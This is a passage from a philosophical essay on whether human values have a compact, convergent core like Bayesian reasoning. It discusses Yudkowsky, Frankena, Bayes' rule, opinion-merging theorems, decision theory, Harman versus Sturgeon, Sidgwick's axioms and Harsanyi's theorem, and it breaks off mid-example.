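# Whether human values have a compact, convergent core comparable to principles of reasoning

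## What it would mean for values to have a core

People hold many things to be good, bad, right, wrong or worth wanting. Some of these evaluative commitments are general principles, such as that suffering is bad. Others are verdicts on single cases, such as that a friend should not have read a particular letter. Human values have a compact core if a few principles lie behind all these commitments, and the core is convergent if people who reflected well on what they value would arrive at the same principles. Philosophers disagree about whether values have such a core. The question belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

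The question, as now framed, compares values with reasoning about facts. In *Complexity of value*, an article last edited in April 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that truth-finding has a simple core, consisting of a preference for simpler hypotheses and Bayesian updating, which means revising the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. Natural selection favoured early humans who could find fruit trees, avoid poisonous snakes and notice who was plotting against them. Understanding planetary orbits did not help them survive, yet their descendants worked out the orbits and later general relativity because, on this account, the same ability solves both small and large problems.

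Yudkowsky claims that values have no such core. He compares them to a machine with many independent gears. Someone who gives good answers to moral problems A, B and C may still go wrong on D, if D depends on a gear that the other three didn't involve. Yudkowsky works on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose goals are good for people, and his worry was practical. If values have no simple core, a designer can't write one down and a system can't pick one up from a few examples. But the claim is about human values, and philosophers have argued over its substance since Plato.

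### Frankena's list

Yudkowsky's main example is a list from *Ethics* (1973), in which the American moral philosopher William Frankena named eighteen kinds of thing that people might value for their own sake. The list covers conditions of body and mind (life and consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness), truth and beauty (truth, knowledge, beautiful objects, the experience of art), dealings with others (virtue, love and friendship, justice, a good reputation) and how a life goes (harmony, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure).

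Every entry is a candidate for intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions, starting with why it is good to help people in need. It is good because their needs are then met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. We can then ask why it is good that people be pleased. At some point the only answer left is "it just is", and the thing we are asking about then has intrinsic value.

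Yudkowsky presents Frankena's list as things that many cultures and people seem to value. Frankena didn't survey cultures, though. He gathered philosophers' proposals about what it is rational to desire for its own sake, and he called the entries candidates. The list is a very good catalogue of such proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it includes almost any philosopher's answer, though it conspicuously omits wilderness, species and other parts of nature. The list doesn't establish how many of the candidates are valuable for their own sake, since some may be valuable only because of others.

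People who gain a little freedom often become a little happier, so someone who cared only about happiness would often have reason to promote freedom. To test whether freedom matters only because of happiness, Yudkowsky looks for some third thing that would produce happiness better than freedom does. For an agent with enormous power that wanted only happiness, free people would be an inefficient way to get it. The agent would do better to make a vast number of brains and hold each one at maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks that this world lacks something valuable cares about more than happiness.

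The missing thing might be love, knowledge or contact with reality rather than freedom. To test freedom alone, one would have to remove only freedom, keep friendships, knowledge and happiness the same, and see whether the loss still seems to matter. In 1912 the British philosopher G. E. Moore made a broader comparison of this kind, between a world that contains only pleasure and a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. He found it absurd to prefer the first. A convinced hedonist (someone who holds that only pleasure has intrinsic value) can still prefer it. Such tests are good at revealing what a person values, but they are much less likely to persuade someone who already accepts the odd result.

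Frankena also simplified the list of eighteen. He concluded that the entries, apart from those that describe the overall pattern of a life, are good because of one or both of two factors: some kind of satisfaction and some kind of excellence. This theory is less compact than it sounds, because he also held that satisfactions differ in kind and cannot be placed on a single scale. He thought each activity has its own standard of excellence too, so much of the detail removed from the list reappears in the separate standards for gymnastics, history, painting and so on.

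### Compact, shared and convergent

People who say that values have a core may mean any of three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

People who say that values have a core may mean that values are *compact*, so that a few short principles, together with the facts, would generate them. The usual measure of compactness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity because a one-line program prints them. So do the first million digits of pi, which look patternless but follow from a short formula. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. In these terms, Yudkowsky's thesis is that nobody could encode Frankena's list in a page of code. Pi is a reason for some caution about that thesis, since a short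 program can generate something that looks complicated.

Strings like the coin tosses vastly outnumber the others, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Yudkowsky writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes will compress to 990 bytes. This is true, but 1 in 1,024 is roughly the share that would compress by ten *bits*. For ten bytes, the share is about one in a million billion billion. He takes the rarity of compressible strings as a reason to expect, before looking at any particular theory, that values will not compress. This inference depends on the assumption that values resemble a string picked at random, and many things do not. For example, tables of planetary positions fill volumes but follow from a few lines of physics and some starting measurements.

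For values to have a compact core in the sense at issue, there must be short principles that a person could state and apply. Yudkowsky sets aside two kinds of short program that don't meet this requirement. One is a pointer, such as "do whatever people would want if they thought about it", which is short because all the content is in the people. The other is a program that re-runs evolution, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one turns out much like humanity. That program might be tiny, but it would give nobody a principle to reason with.

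Values may instead be *shared*, meaning that people hold the same ones now, or *convergent*, meaning that people with different starting points would come to hold the same ones if they were better informed and reflected more. Philosophers call this imagined improvement in information and reasoning *idealisation*.

Each property can occur without the other two. Frankena lists several one-line theories of the good: Epicurus said it was pleasure, Augustine communion with God, and Nietzsche power, by which he meant every excellence of the human spirit. Suppose an Epicurean and a Nietzschean would each keep their view whatever facts and arguments they heard. Both would have compact values, but they would not share them or converge.

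The members of a species could all have the same four hundred likes and aversions, with no pattern among them. Their values would be shared but not compact. If their agreement also depends on a false belief, perhaps in a god who commands all four hundred, it may break up once they learn the truth, with each member keeping a different part. Values could also be convergent without being shared or compact. A population might disagree about nearly everything today and still arrive, after long reflection, at the same list of unrelated goods.

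In real cases, the answer can depend on whether one compares verdicts or principles. Frankena considers societies in which children believe they should put their parents to death before old age. If they believe this because they think parents fare better in the hereafter when they enter it able-bodied, then they reach a different verdict from people elsewhere but accept the same principle, that children should do the best they can for their parents. If both groups held the same beliefs about the hereafter, their verdicts would probably converge too. So a survey that finds different moral verdicts in two places shows that those verdicts are not shared, but it doesn't settle whether they would converge.

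Agreement can mislead in the same way. Frankena thought that human nature is much the same everywhere and that everyone might find some good in each of the eighteen items on his list. Yet he expected people to rank them differently, since some need more peace and security and others more adventure. Two people can endorse all eighteen goods and still disagree about every choice between them, so an account of values that omits their weights misses much of what people care about.

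### Rightness and everything else

A compact account of moral rightness would not be a compact account of everything people value. Frankena's own theory illustrates the difference. He thought two principles were enough to yield all our duties: beneficence (doing good and preventing harm) and justice, which he understood as equal treatment. The duty not to injure anyone follows from beneficence, and equality before the law follows from justice. The duty to tell the truth may follow from either principle alone. The rule of keeping promises serves both principles when people generally accept it.

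Frankena's two principles are about as short as a moral theory gets, and they still tell people to do good without specifying what is good. *Value theory* (2014) points out that a principle such as "produce the best outcome" has no definite implications without an account of what makes outcomes good. Frankena's account is the long list, or the two factors with all their separate standards. He also conceded that beneficence and justice can conflict and that he knew of no formula that would always settle the conflict, so his two principles do not determine every verdict even when all the facts are known.

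The reverse combination also exists. In Frankena's rough classification, Joseph Butler, Kant and Henry Sidgwick were hedonists about the good but denied that right action is simply a matter of producing the most pleasure. On other theories, the good for a person is whatever she wants. Such a theory can be stated in one line, but it doesn't make her wants any simpler. Much of what people want, such as a house by the sea or a certain kind of music, has little to do with right and wrong.

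### Finding principles, and what would make them true

Anyone who looks for the principles behind their own commitments will probably use some version of reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. In its simplest form, a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about cases until they fit together, a state that is also called reflective equilibrium. For example, if she accepts the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that it would be right to lie to save a life, she has to weaken the principle or give up the judgement.

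In the narrow form of reflective equilibrium, according to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a person seeks the fewest principles that will organise her judgements. Because she may also drop judgements that don't fit, she is likely to finish with more compact values than she began with. It can then be hard to tell whether her values already had a core or the method created one. The definition also doesn't guarantee that two people who each reach an equilibrium will reach the same one.

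Even if people did converge on the same values, it would remain open whether they had discovered something or merely come to agree. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or would think, and moral anti-realists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the difference with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, and everybody could be wrong about that. But if everybody thought it was worth less than its current price of $1,000, it would be worth less. Realists think the wrongness of cruelty is like the carbon, and some anti-realists think it is like the price. Other anti-realists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth at all, or that they aim at truth but always fail to reach it.

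Neither moral realism nor anti-realism settles whether values have a core. A realist can believe that there are many unconnected moral truths, and can also believe that people are bad at finding them, in which case even careful reflection might not lead people to agree. An anti-realist can expect people to converge simply because human minds are alike. But if there are moral truths and people can find them, that would explain convergence without relying on the accidents of human psychology.

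Writers on the question have defended four main positions. Some hold that the commitments worth keeping follow from a few principles once the facts are known. Others, including Yudkowsky, hold that values are many and that no short rule generates them. A third group holds that evolution gave humans a common core of motives and moral responses, whatever their customs, though this core could still be very complex. A fourth holds that values are contingent products of accidents of evolution, culture and upbringing, and that reflection would lead different people to different conclusions.

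## How compact and convergent the principles of reasoning are

Yudkowsky's comparison assumes that reasoning about facts has a short set of rules and that people who follow them end up agreeing. Both are roughly right, but only under certain conditions, which values may not meet.

### Bayes' rule and a coin

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.9 for a hypothesis is the same as odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. To update on new evidence, a person multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

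odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, and that a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. Heads is 1.5 times as probable if the coin is biased as if it is fair (0.75 ÷ 0.5), and tails is half as probable (0.25 ÷ 0.5). Before the first toss, Ruth gives the bias a probability of 0.9 and Omar gives it 0.1; these are their priors. They then see 15 heads in 20 tosses, which multiplies the odds of bias by about 13.7 (1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵). Ruth's odds rise from 9 to about 123, and Omar's from one ninth to about 1.5. The table converts the odds back to probabilities and adds a third person, Ivan, who starts out certain that the coin is fair.

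| Probability that the coin is biased | Ruth | Omar | Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tosses | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After 15 heads in 20 tosses | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After 30 heads in 40 tosses | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0 |

Ruth's odds are 81 times Omar's at every stage. The two come to agree because both their probabilities approach 1, where even a large ratio between odds corresponds to a small difference in probability. Ivan's odds stay at zero because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

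Ruth and Omar also agree from the start about how probable heads is on each hypothesis. When people disagree about such probabilities, the same evidence can move their beliefs further apart. Suppose a man who has examined the coin tells them that it is biased. Ruth thinks he is right 80% of the time, and Omar thinks he is wrong 80% of the time. If both follow the rule correctly, Ruth multiplies her odds that the coin is biased by four, and Omar divides his by four.

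### The case for the rule

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians accept two core norms. A person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and she should revise them by conditionalisation, which means dropping every possibility that the new evidence excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Bayes' rule follows from the two norms.

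The best-known argument for the rules of probability is about betting. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and its denial 0.30, which add up to 1.05. If she bets as she believes, she will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

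David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to conditionalisation. Suppose a patient thinks that a medical test has a 50% chance of coming out positive, and that she has a 60% chance of having the disease if it does. But she plans to raise her confidence only to 50% after a positive result. A bookmaker can then guarantee that she loses $5 by selling her two bets at prices she considers fair. The first costs $60, pays $100 if the test is positive and she has the disease, and is refunded if the test is negative. The second costs $5 and pays $10 if the test is positive. If the test is negative, she gets her $60 back and loses $5 on the second bet. If it is positive, she gains $5 on the second bet but loses $10 on the first, because the bookmaker buys it back for $50, its fair price by her new opinion.

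The Stanford Encyclopedia raises two objections to arguments of this kind. First, degrees of belief need not match betting behaviour, since someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a bet on something she firmly believes. Second, avoiding a sure loss of money seems to be a practical reason for having certain beliefs, whereas we wanted a reason connected with their truth.

Arguments from accuracy are meant to supply such a reason. One common score penalises a belief by the square of its distance from 1 if it is true, or from 0 if it is false. The person with 0.75 and 0.30 would have a slightly lower total penalty with 0.725 and 0.275, whether the claim is true (0.151 against 0.153) or false (1.051 against 1.053). So she can tell, without knowing whether the claim is true, that her beliefs are less accurate than they might be.

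In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) defended the rule for revising beliefs on grounds of accuracy, proving that, under certain conditions, conditionalisation is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility measures how good a set of beliefs is given the actual state of the world. Before the test, for example, the patient can ask how confident she should plan to be if it comes out positive. According to her current probabilities, the chance of disease would then be 60%, so she expects a penalty of 0.24 on the squared score if she plans to be 60% confident, and 0.25 if she plans to be 50% confident. This reasoning relies on the probabilities she already has, so someone with absurd priors would also expect conditionalisation to serve her best. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) aims for a stronger defence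 that doesn't depend on what a person expects.

Many Bayesians also accept the two norms because these few principles account for a wide range of good scientific practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this is an argument from reflective equilibrium. The case for the rules of reasoning therefore rests partly on the method that moral philosophers use, so it would be unfair to demand a firmer foundation for ethics.

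### When opinions merge

The agreement between Ruth and Omar is an instance of a more general theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a version in which two people watch the same endless stream of data. If Ruth gives a nonzero probability to every event that Omar does, then Omar must be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. If Omar also gives a nonzero probability to every event that Ruth does, then Ruth must be certain of this too.

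The condition is more demanding than it looks, because it applies to infinite sequences of tosses. Ivan and Ruth agree that any finite run of heads is possible, but Ruth gives some probability to the coin landing heads 75% of the time in the long run, and Ivan gives it none. If the coin does have that bias, his forecast for the next toss stays at 50% while hers approaches 75%. Ivan nevertheless remains certain that Ruth will come to agree with him, because her prior left open that the coin is fair.

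This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia cautions that the theorem concerns what the parties must believe about their future agreement. That agreement may not happen, or may take too long to be useful. The proof also relies on a disputed axiom about adding the probabilities of infinitely many propositions.

*Convergence of opinions* (Vovk, 2023) proves a version that avoids the first of these worries, in which either the two forecasters converge or at least one is discredited. Here, a forecaster is discredited if someone could become infinitely rich by betting at his odds without ever risking more than she has. Ivan offers even odds on every toss. A gambler who stakes half her money on heads each time will have multiplied it by 13.7 after 15 heads in 20 tosses, and by 187 after 30 in 40. These multiples equal the likelihood ratios. Other people will therefore have a very good reason to ignore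 Ivan, even though he will never see a reason to change his mind.

Real evidence is often less certain than the observed result of a coin toss. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, Huttegger (2015) extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to one type of updating on uncertain evidence.

### Priors and the language of simplicity

The two norms do not determine what probabilities anyone should start with. Suppose we have seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Someone who treats the colour of each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin will still give the next one a probability of one half of being black. She breaks no law of probability, though it seems obvious that she should expect a black raven. Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. The merging theorem doesn't solve it, because it requires people to agree beforehand on what is possible, which is already a great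 deal of agreement. She fails that condition because she gives no probability to an endless run of black ravens.

Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, often through a principle of indifference, under which people should give two claims equal probability if their evidence favours neither. But the answer can depend on how they describe the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a square has sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If we spread our confidence evenly over lengths, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is one third. If we spread it evenly over areas, from 1 to 16 square centimetres, the chance is one fifth. Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for a prior that would stay the same under a change of units, and their approach gives one half.

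A preference for simpler hypotheses, the other half of Yudkowsky's core, could often settle which hypothesis to favor when several fit the evidence. But what counts as simple may depend on language too. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds first examined after that date.

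Goodman argued that "grue" is more complicated than "green" only in English, where the definition of "grue" mentions a date. If a language's basic words were "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" is "grue" with the colours swapped, its speakers would have to mention the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness, since the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. But adding a translator turns a program in one language into a program in another, so the complexities measured in two languages can differ by at most the translator's length. Suppose two people halve a hypothesis's prior for every extra bit of program, and their languages differ by 100 bits in how much longer the program for a biased coin is than the program for a fair one. Their odds then differ by a factor of about 10^30.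 If the coin is biased, each toss supplies about 0.19 bits of evidence on average, so about 530 tosses would offset the difference.

But in the grue case, no number of emeralds examined before the date can separate the two hypotheses. People agree that emeralds are green because they already find "green" the more natural category. So part of the convergence on factual questions comes from what people share before they see any evidence. Natural selection presumably gave them this tendency, which raises a doubt about factual judgement similar to a familiar one about moral judgement.

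The rule also does not cover how to invent new hypotheses, or how to respond to discovering what a theory implies. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory, although he had no new observation on which to conditionalise. A strict Bayesian would never have been in his position, because she would already know all the logical consequences of her theories.

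### Does evidence permit more than one response?

Philosophers disagree about whether good reasoning leaves any freedom in what to believe. According to the uniqueness thesis, which Roger White has defended, a given body of evidence makes only one attitude towards any claim rational. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes makes more than one attitude rational.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism with Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Some of them may be irrational, but it's hard to believe that all but one camp must be. A defender of uniqueness can reply that no two people have quite the same evidence, because they have had different lives. Schoenfield doubts that this covers every case, since palaeontologists get their evidence from books and papers they can all read. If the layout of grocery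 stores in Ohio counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has shopped in Ohio.

She also thinks uniqueness requires implausible precision. Its defenders must think that some exact number of observed black ravens, perhaps 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black. No general principle of reasoning seems to determine that number.

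White replies by supposing that there are two pills, one that would make you believe a claim and one that would make you believe its denial. He argues that if the evidence permits both beliefs, you have no reason to study it, because taking a pill at random would also give you a permissible belief. Schoenfield answers that what a person should believe depends partly on her standards for weighing evidence, and that having those standards partly involves thinking that they lead to the truth. A pill that changed only her belief might leave her with one that her standards count against, while a pill that also changed her standards would give her standards that she now considers less reliable. So she has a reason to study the evidence, even though she accepts that other people's standards are rational.

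A permissivist can't defend her standards without relying on them, but neither can a defender of uniqueness like White, who must use the standards he considers uniquely rational to argue for them. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* objects instead that permissivists have looked for counterexamples to uniqueness without explaining when rationality permits more than one response to the same evidence and when it doesn't.

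Schoenfield's answer to the pills seems right to me, but it doesn't settle whether people would converge. If standards are like priors, and each person's standards give some probability to the others' conclusions, then more evidence should bring their conclusions closer together. The palaeontologists may disagree only because, like Ruth and Omar after ten tosses, they haven't seen enough evidence. But if their standards differ in the way that "green" and "grue" differ, more evidence of the same kind won't bring them to agree.

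### How many explanatory virtues reduce to the rule

Scientists and philosophers praise explanations for many qualities, such as accuracy, unity, predictive power and simplicity. At first sight this list is as miscellaneous as Frankena's list of goods. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, tried to show that these qualities are parts of a single Bayesian calculation. When they took the logarithm of Bayes' rule, the multiplication became addition, and they could split an explanation's score into separate terms:

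score = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + contextual factors

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each fact alone. Co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the facts together than it would by treating them separately. Suppose a disease causes both a fever and a rash in half of all patients, and neither in the rest. For a patient with both symptoms, the disease predicts each one with probability one half, and multiplying these gives one quarter. But the probability of both together is one half, so the disease gains a factor of two for co-explanation.

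Two more virtues, power and unification, are respectively the descriptiveness and co-explanation that we should expect in advance from an explanation if it is true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also use the scheme to diagnose bad reasoning. Conspiracy theories often score very well on descriptiveness and co-explanation, because they account for stray facts that the official story leaves out and connect them through a hidden plot. Their supporters go wrong by giving too little weight to simplicity, or to background knowledge about which institutions to trust.

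This reduction works for only part of the list. Descriptiveness and co-explanation follow from Bayes' rule by algebra, but simplicity enters through the prior. Wojtowicz and DeDeo define simplicity as any function that measures how straightforward an explanation is, with the right choice depending on context. Power and unification also belong to the prior, and either can be a vice as well as a virtue, since the world may be less orderly than a powerful theory implies. Some of the terms also depend on the choice of variables. If doctors recorded temperature minus blood oxygen instead of temperature, an explanation could lose co-explanation and gain descriptiveness without changing the total.

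The example should still make us cautious about long lists of values, since some apparently separate goods may turn out to be parts of one calculation. But Wojtowicz and DeDeo knew what they were calculating, because every virtue on their list bears on how probable an explanation is. Anyone who wants to unify Frankena's list in the same way must first say what quantity the goods on it contribute to.

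### Coherent preferences

The accuracy arguments borrow their method from decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains. Decision theory has a compact core of its own, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Their axioms apply to preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities:

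- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A or C to one that gives B or C with the same probabilities.

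Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms acts as if she had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and always preferred the lottery with the highest expected utility. The proof also shows how to find the numbers. Her best outcome gets 1 and her worst gets 0. If she is indifferent between a week in Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the week has a utility of 0.7.

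Even these axioms have critics. The French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. They prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the other 89% of cases, where both options pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

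The axioms place almost no limit on what a person wants, which matters more for the question about values. A saint and a miser can both satisfy them, and so can the man David Hume imagined, who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, but it may still be enormously complex, with a separate entry for each outcome. Harsanyi's theorem gets a more substantial moral conclusion from axioms like these, but it needs further assumptions to do so.

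Utilities therefore resemble priors because formal rules don't determine either, but evidence can correct a prior. A new fact may change a person's mind about which act will lead to which outcome, but nothing in the axioms would make her want the outcome more or less. Two people may both support a dam, one for the electricity and the other because she believes it won't harm the salmon. If both learn that it will kill the salmon, they will be better informed but will start to disagree.

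### What could be evidence for values

For values to converge as factual beliefs do, something would have to serve as evidence for them, as the coin tosses did. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that nothing does. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton," the best explanation of her observation includes the proton, so the observation is evidence for it. Suppose instead that you turn a corner, see some children set fire to a cat, and immediately seem to see that this is wrong. Harman argued that we can explain your reaction by what the children did and by your psychology and upbringing, without assuming that the act really is wrong, so your reaction is not evidence that it is.

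Nicholas Sturgeon replied in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that a natural way to test whether one thing helps to explain another is to ask what would have happened without it. An act exactly like the children's in every other respect would also be wrong, so to imagine that their act wasn't wrong, we have to imagine a different act, perhaps one in which they did nothing to hurt the cat. You wouldn't have condemned that act, so by this test the wrongness of what the children did helps to explain your reaction. Sturgeon also noted that people often explain events by moral facts, as when they say that Hitler did what he did because he was morally depraved.

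Harman could object that Sturgeon's test assumes a moral view, since we need one to decide which changes would make the act innocent. Sturgeon anticipated this and answered that the physicist needs a theory too, because a vapour trail is evidence of a proton only to someone who already accepts a good deal of physics. He saw no reason to forbid relying on background theory in ethics if we allow it in physics.

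I think Sturgeon's reply succeeds as a defence of moral explanation but gives much less support to convergence. Suppose someone thinks animals don't matter morally and that the children did wrong only because they damaged a neighbour's property. He can run the same test. On his view, if the act hadn't been wrong, the cat would have belonged to nobody, and he wouldn't have objected. The test supports his view as well as it supports yours. Ruth and Omar converged because they agreed on how probable heads was on each hypothesis, whereas in the moral case each side uses its own moral theory to decide what its reactions are evidence of.

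However, Harman's argument doesn't prove that people's values won't converge. Even if moral facts explain no observations, people might converge because they respond to the same arguments, or because they have similar feelings about cases and give those feelings similar weight. Their judgements about cases would then produce agreement as shared evidence does, whether or not they were evidence of anything beyond human psychology.

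### The standard for values

It would be too much to ask that a few principles generate all of a person's values from nothing, since Bayes' rule doesn't do that for beliefs. It would be too little to ask that her values be coherent, since the miser's are. Values have a core comparable to that of reasoning if they meet two requirements:

- **Compactness.** A few principles that people can state and apply, together with the facts and a modest stock of starting commitments, determine most of what they should value and how they should revise it.
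- **Convergence.** People who start with different commitments, but don't rule out each other's views in advance, come closer together as they share more information, experience and argument. They needn't agree at once or give every consideration the same weight at the start, but they must agree well enough on what counts for and against a value that further reflection narrows the gap.

A long list of goods with no rule for weighing them would not be compact. If two open-minded people knew the same facts and understood each other's arguments but still disagreed as much as ever, that would be evidence against convergence.

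## The view that a few principles suffice

Several moral philosophers have proposed short sets of principles that, together with the facts, would yield the rest of ethics. In one of the most careful attempts, *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick searched ordinary morality for principles as certain as the axioms of arithmetic (Sidgwick 1907).

### Sidgwick's axioms

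Sidgwick set four tests for an axiom. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must seem self-evident on careful reflection, and not just because it is familiar or agreeable. It must be consistent with the other axioms. Finally, it must not be denied by people who are as likely to be right as oneself.

Most moral rules fail these tests. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but the agreement ends when we ask whether a promise still binds someone who made it because of a lie, or for whom keeping it has become ruinous. A rule that answered every such question would have so many qualifications that nobody would call it self-evident. Sidgwick thought that three principles did better:

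- **Justice.** If it would be wrong for you to treat me in a certain way, it is wrong for me to treat you in that way, unless we or our circumstances differ in some respect that gives a reason for it. The mere fact that we are two different people is not such a reason.
- **Prudence.** A person should care equally about every part of her life. She should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, unless the later good is less certain.
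- **Benevolence.** One person's good is no more important than another's. Each of us should therefore give other people's good as much weight as our own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about.

Sidgwick found the last two as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals, but he thought "I ought to speak the truth" needed further justification.

Sidgwick admitted that the axioms are too abstract to tell anyone directly what to do. Justice, for example, only requires people to give a reason when they treat others as they would not want to be treated. But benevolence can explain a good deal once we add facts. It can explain why parents should mostly look after their own children, since people do more good when they concentrate on those closest to them. He also thought that moral codes vary between societies largely because different conduct promotes happiness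 in different places, or because people believe it does. If he was right, a long list of duties follows from one principle and many facts.

However, the four tests may be unfair to ordinary morality. "Always keep your promises" fails them, but "a promise gives you some reason to keep it, which other reasons may outweigh" does much better. Someone who accepts several rules of this weaker kind has principles about as evident as benevolence and does not need to derive them from it.

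Sidgwick presented benevolence as an axiom because he didn't think anyone could derive it from what people want. John Stuart Mill had argued that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick replied that if each person desires only her own happiness, nobody desires the general happiness, and adding up the separate desires doesn't create a desire for it.

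### Self-interest against benevolence

Sidgwick could not prove that an egoist, someone who aims only at her own greatest happiness, is unreasonable. If she claims that her happiness is part of what is good for the world, he can ask why other people's happiness isn't equally good. But she can instead say that it is rational for her to pursue her own happiness because she is concerned with her own life in a way that she isn't concerned with anyone else's. Sidgwick agreed that the distinction between one person and another is fundamental. He accepted benevolence, but he also accepted that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness.

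This conflict comes from the egoist's claim that a person's own happiness should come first. The axiom of prudence is weaker and doesn't create the conflict, since someone could care equally about every moment of her own life and of everyone else's.

If a woman can save two strangers from a fire only by dying herself, benevolence requires her to do it and egoism requires her not to. The two would agree if a God rewarded self-sacrifice, but Sidgwick found no intuition that any such reward exists. Without one, he wrote, practical reason would be "divided against itself" in such cases, and the choice would depend on non-rational impulses. Philosophers call this the dualism of practical reason. Skelton (2025) defines it in *Sidgwick's Ethics* as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality. Harrison writes in *The sanctions of utilitarianism*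 that because of this dualism, Sidgwick considered his whole book a failure when he finished the first edition.

By Sidgwick's own third test, if two apparent axioms conflict, at least one of them needs correction. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have tried to discredit egoism with an evolutionary argument, which Andes (2019) discusses in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*. If both principles stand, Sidgwick's core is still compact, but it doesn't settle what the woman at the fire should do, and two people who accepted all of it could still disagree about that.

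### Harsanyi's theorem

Benevolence also leaves open how to compare a gain for one person with a loss for another. Utilitarians add the gains and subtract the losses. Mill and Sidgwick both took this step for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. An economist later gave an argument for it: John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived the sum from premises that don't mention adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state them in terms of prospects, which are outcomes or gambles between outcomes:

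- **Individual rationality.** The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a utility function represents it.
- **Social rationality.** The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies the same axioms.
- **Ex ante Pareto.** If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that we judge a gamble before we know its result.

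The theorem concerns a fixed population. For two people, Ann and Bob, its conclusion is that some positive weights exist for which

overall value = (Ann's weight × Ann's utility) + (Bob's weight × Bob's utility)

Suppose a town is choosing between three plans for a piece of land. On a scale from 0 (each person's worst outcome) to 10 (their best), plan X gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, plan Y gives Ann 4 and Bob 7, and plan Z gives Ann 10 and Bob 0.

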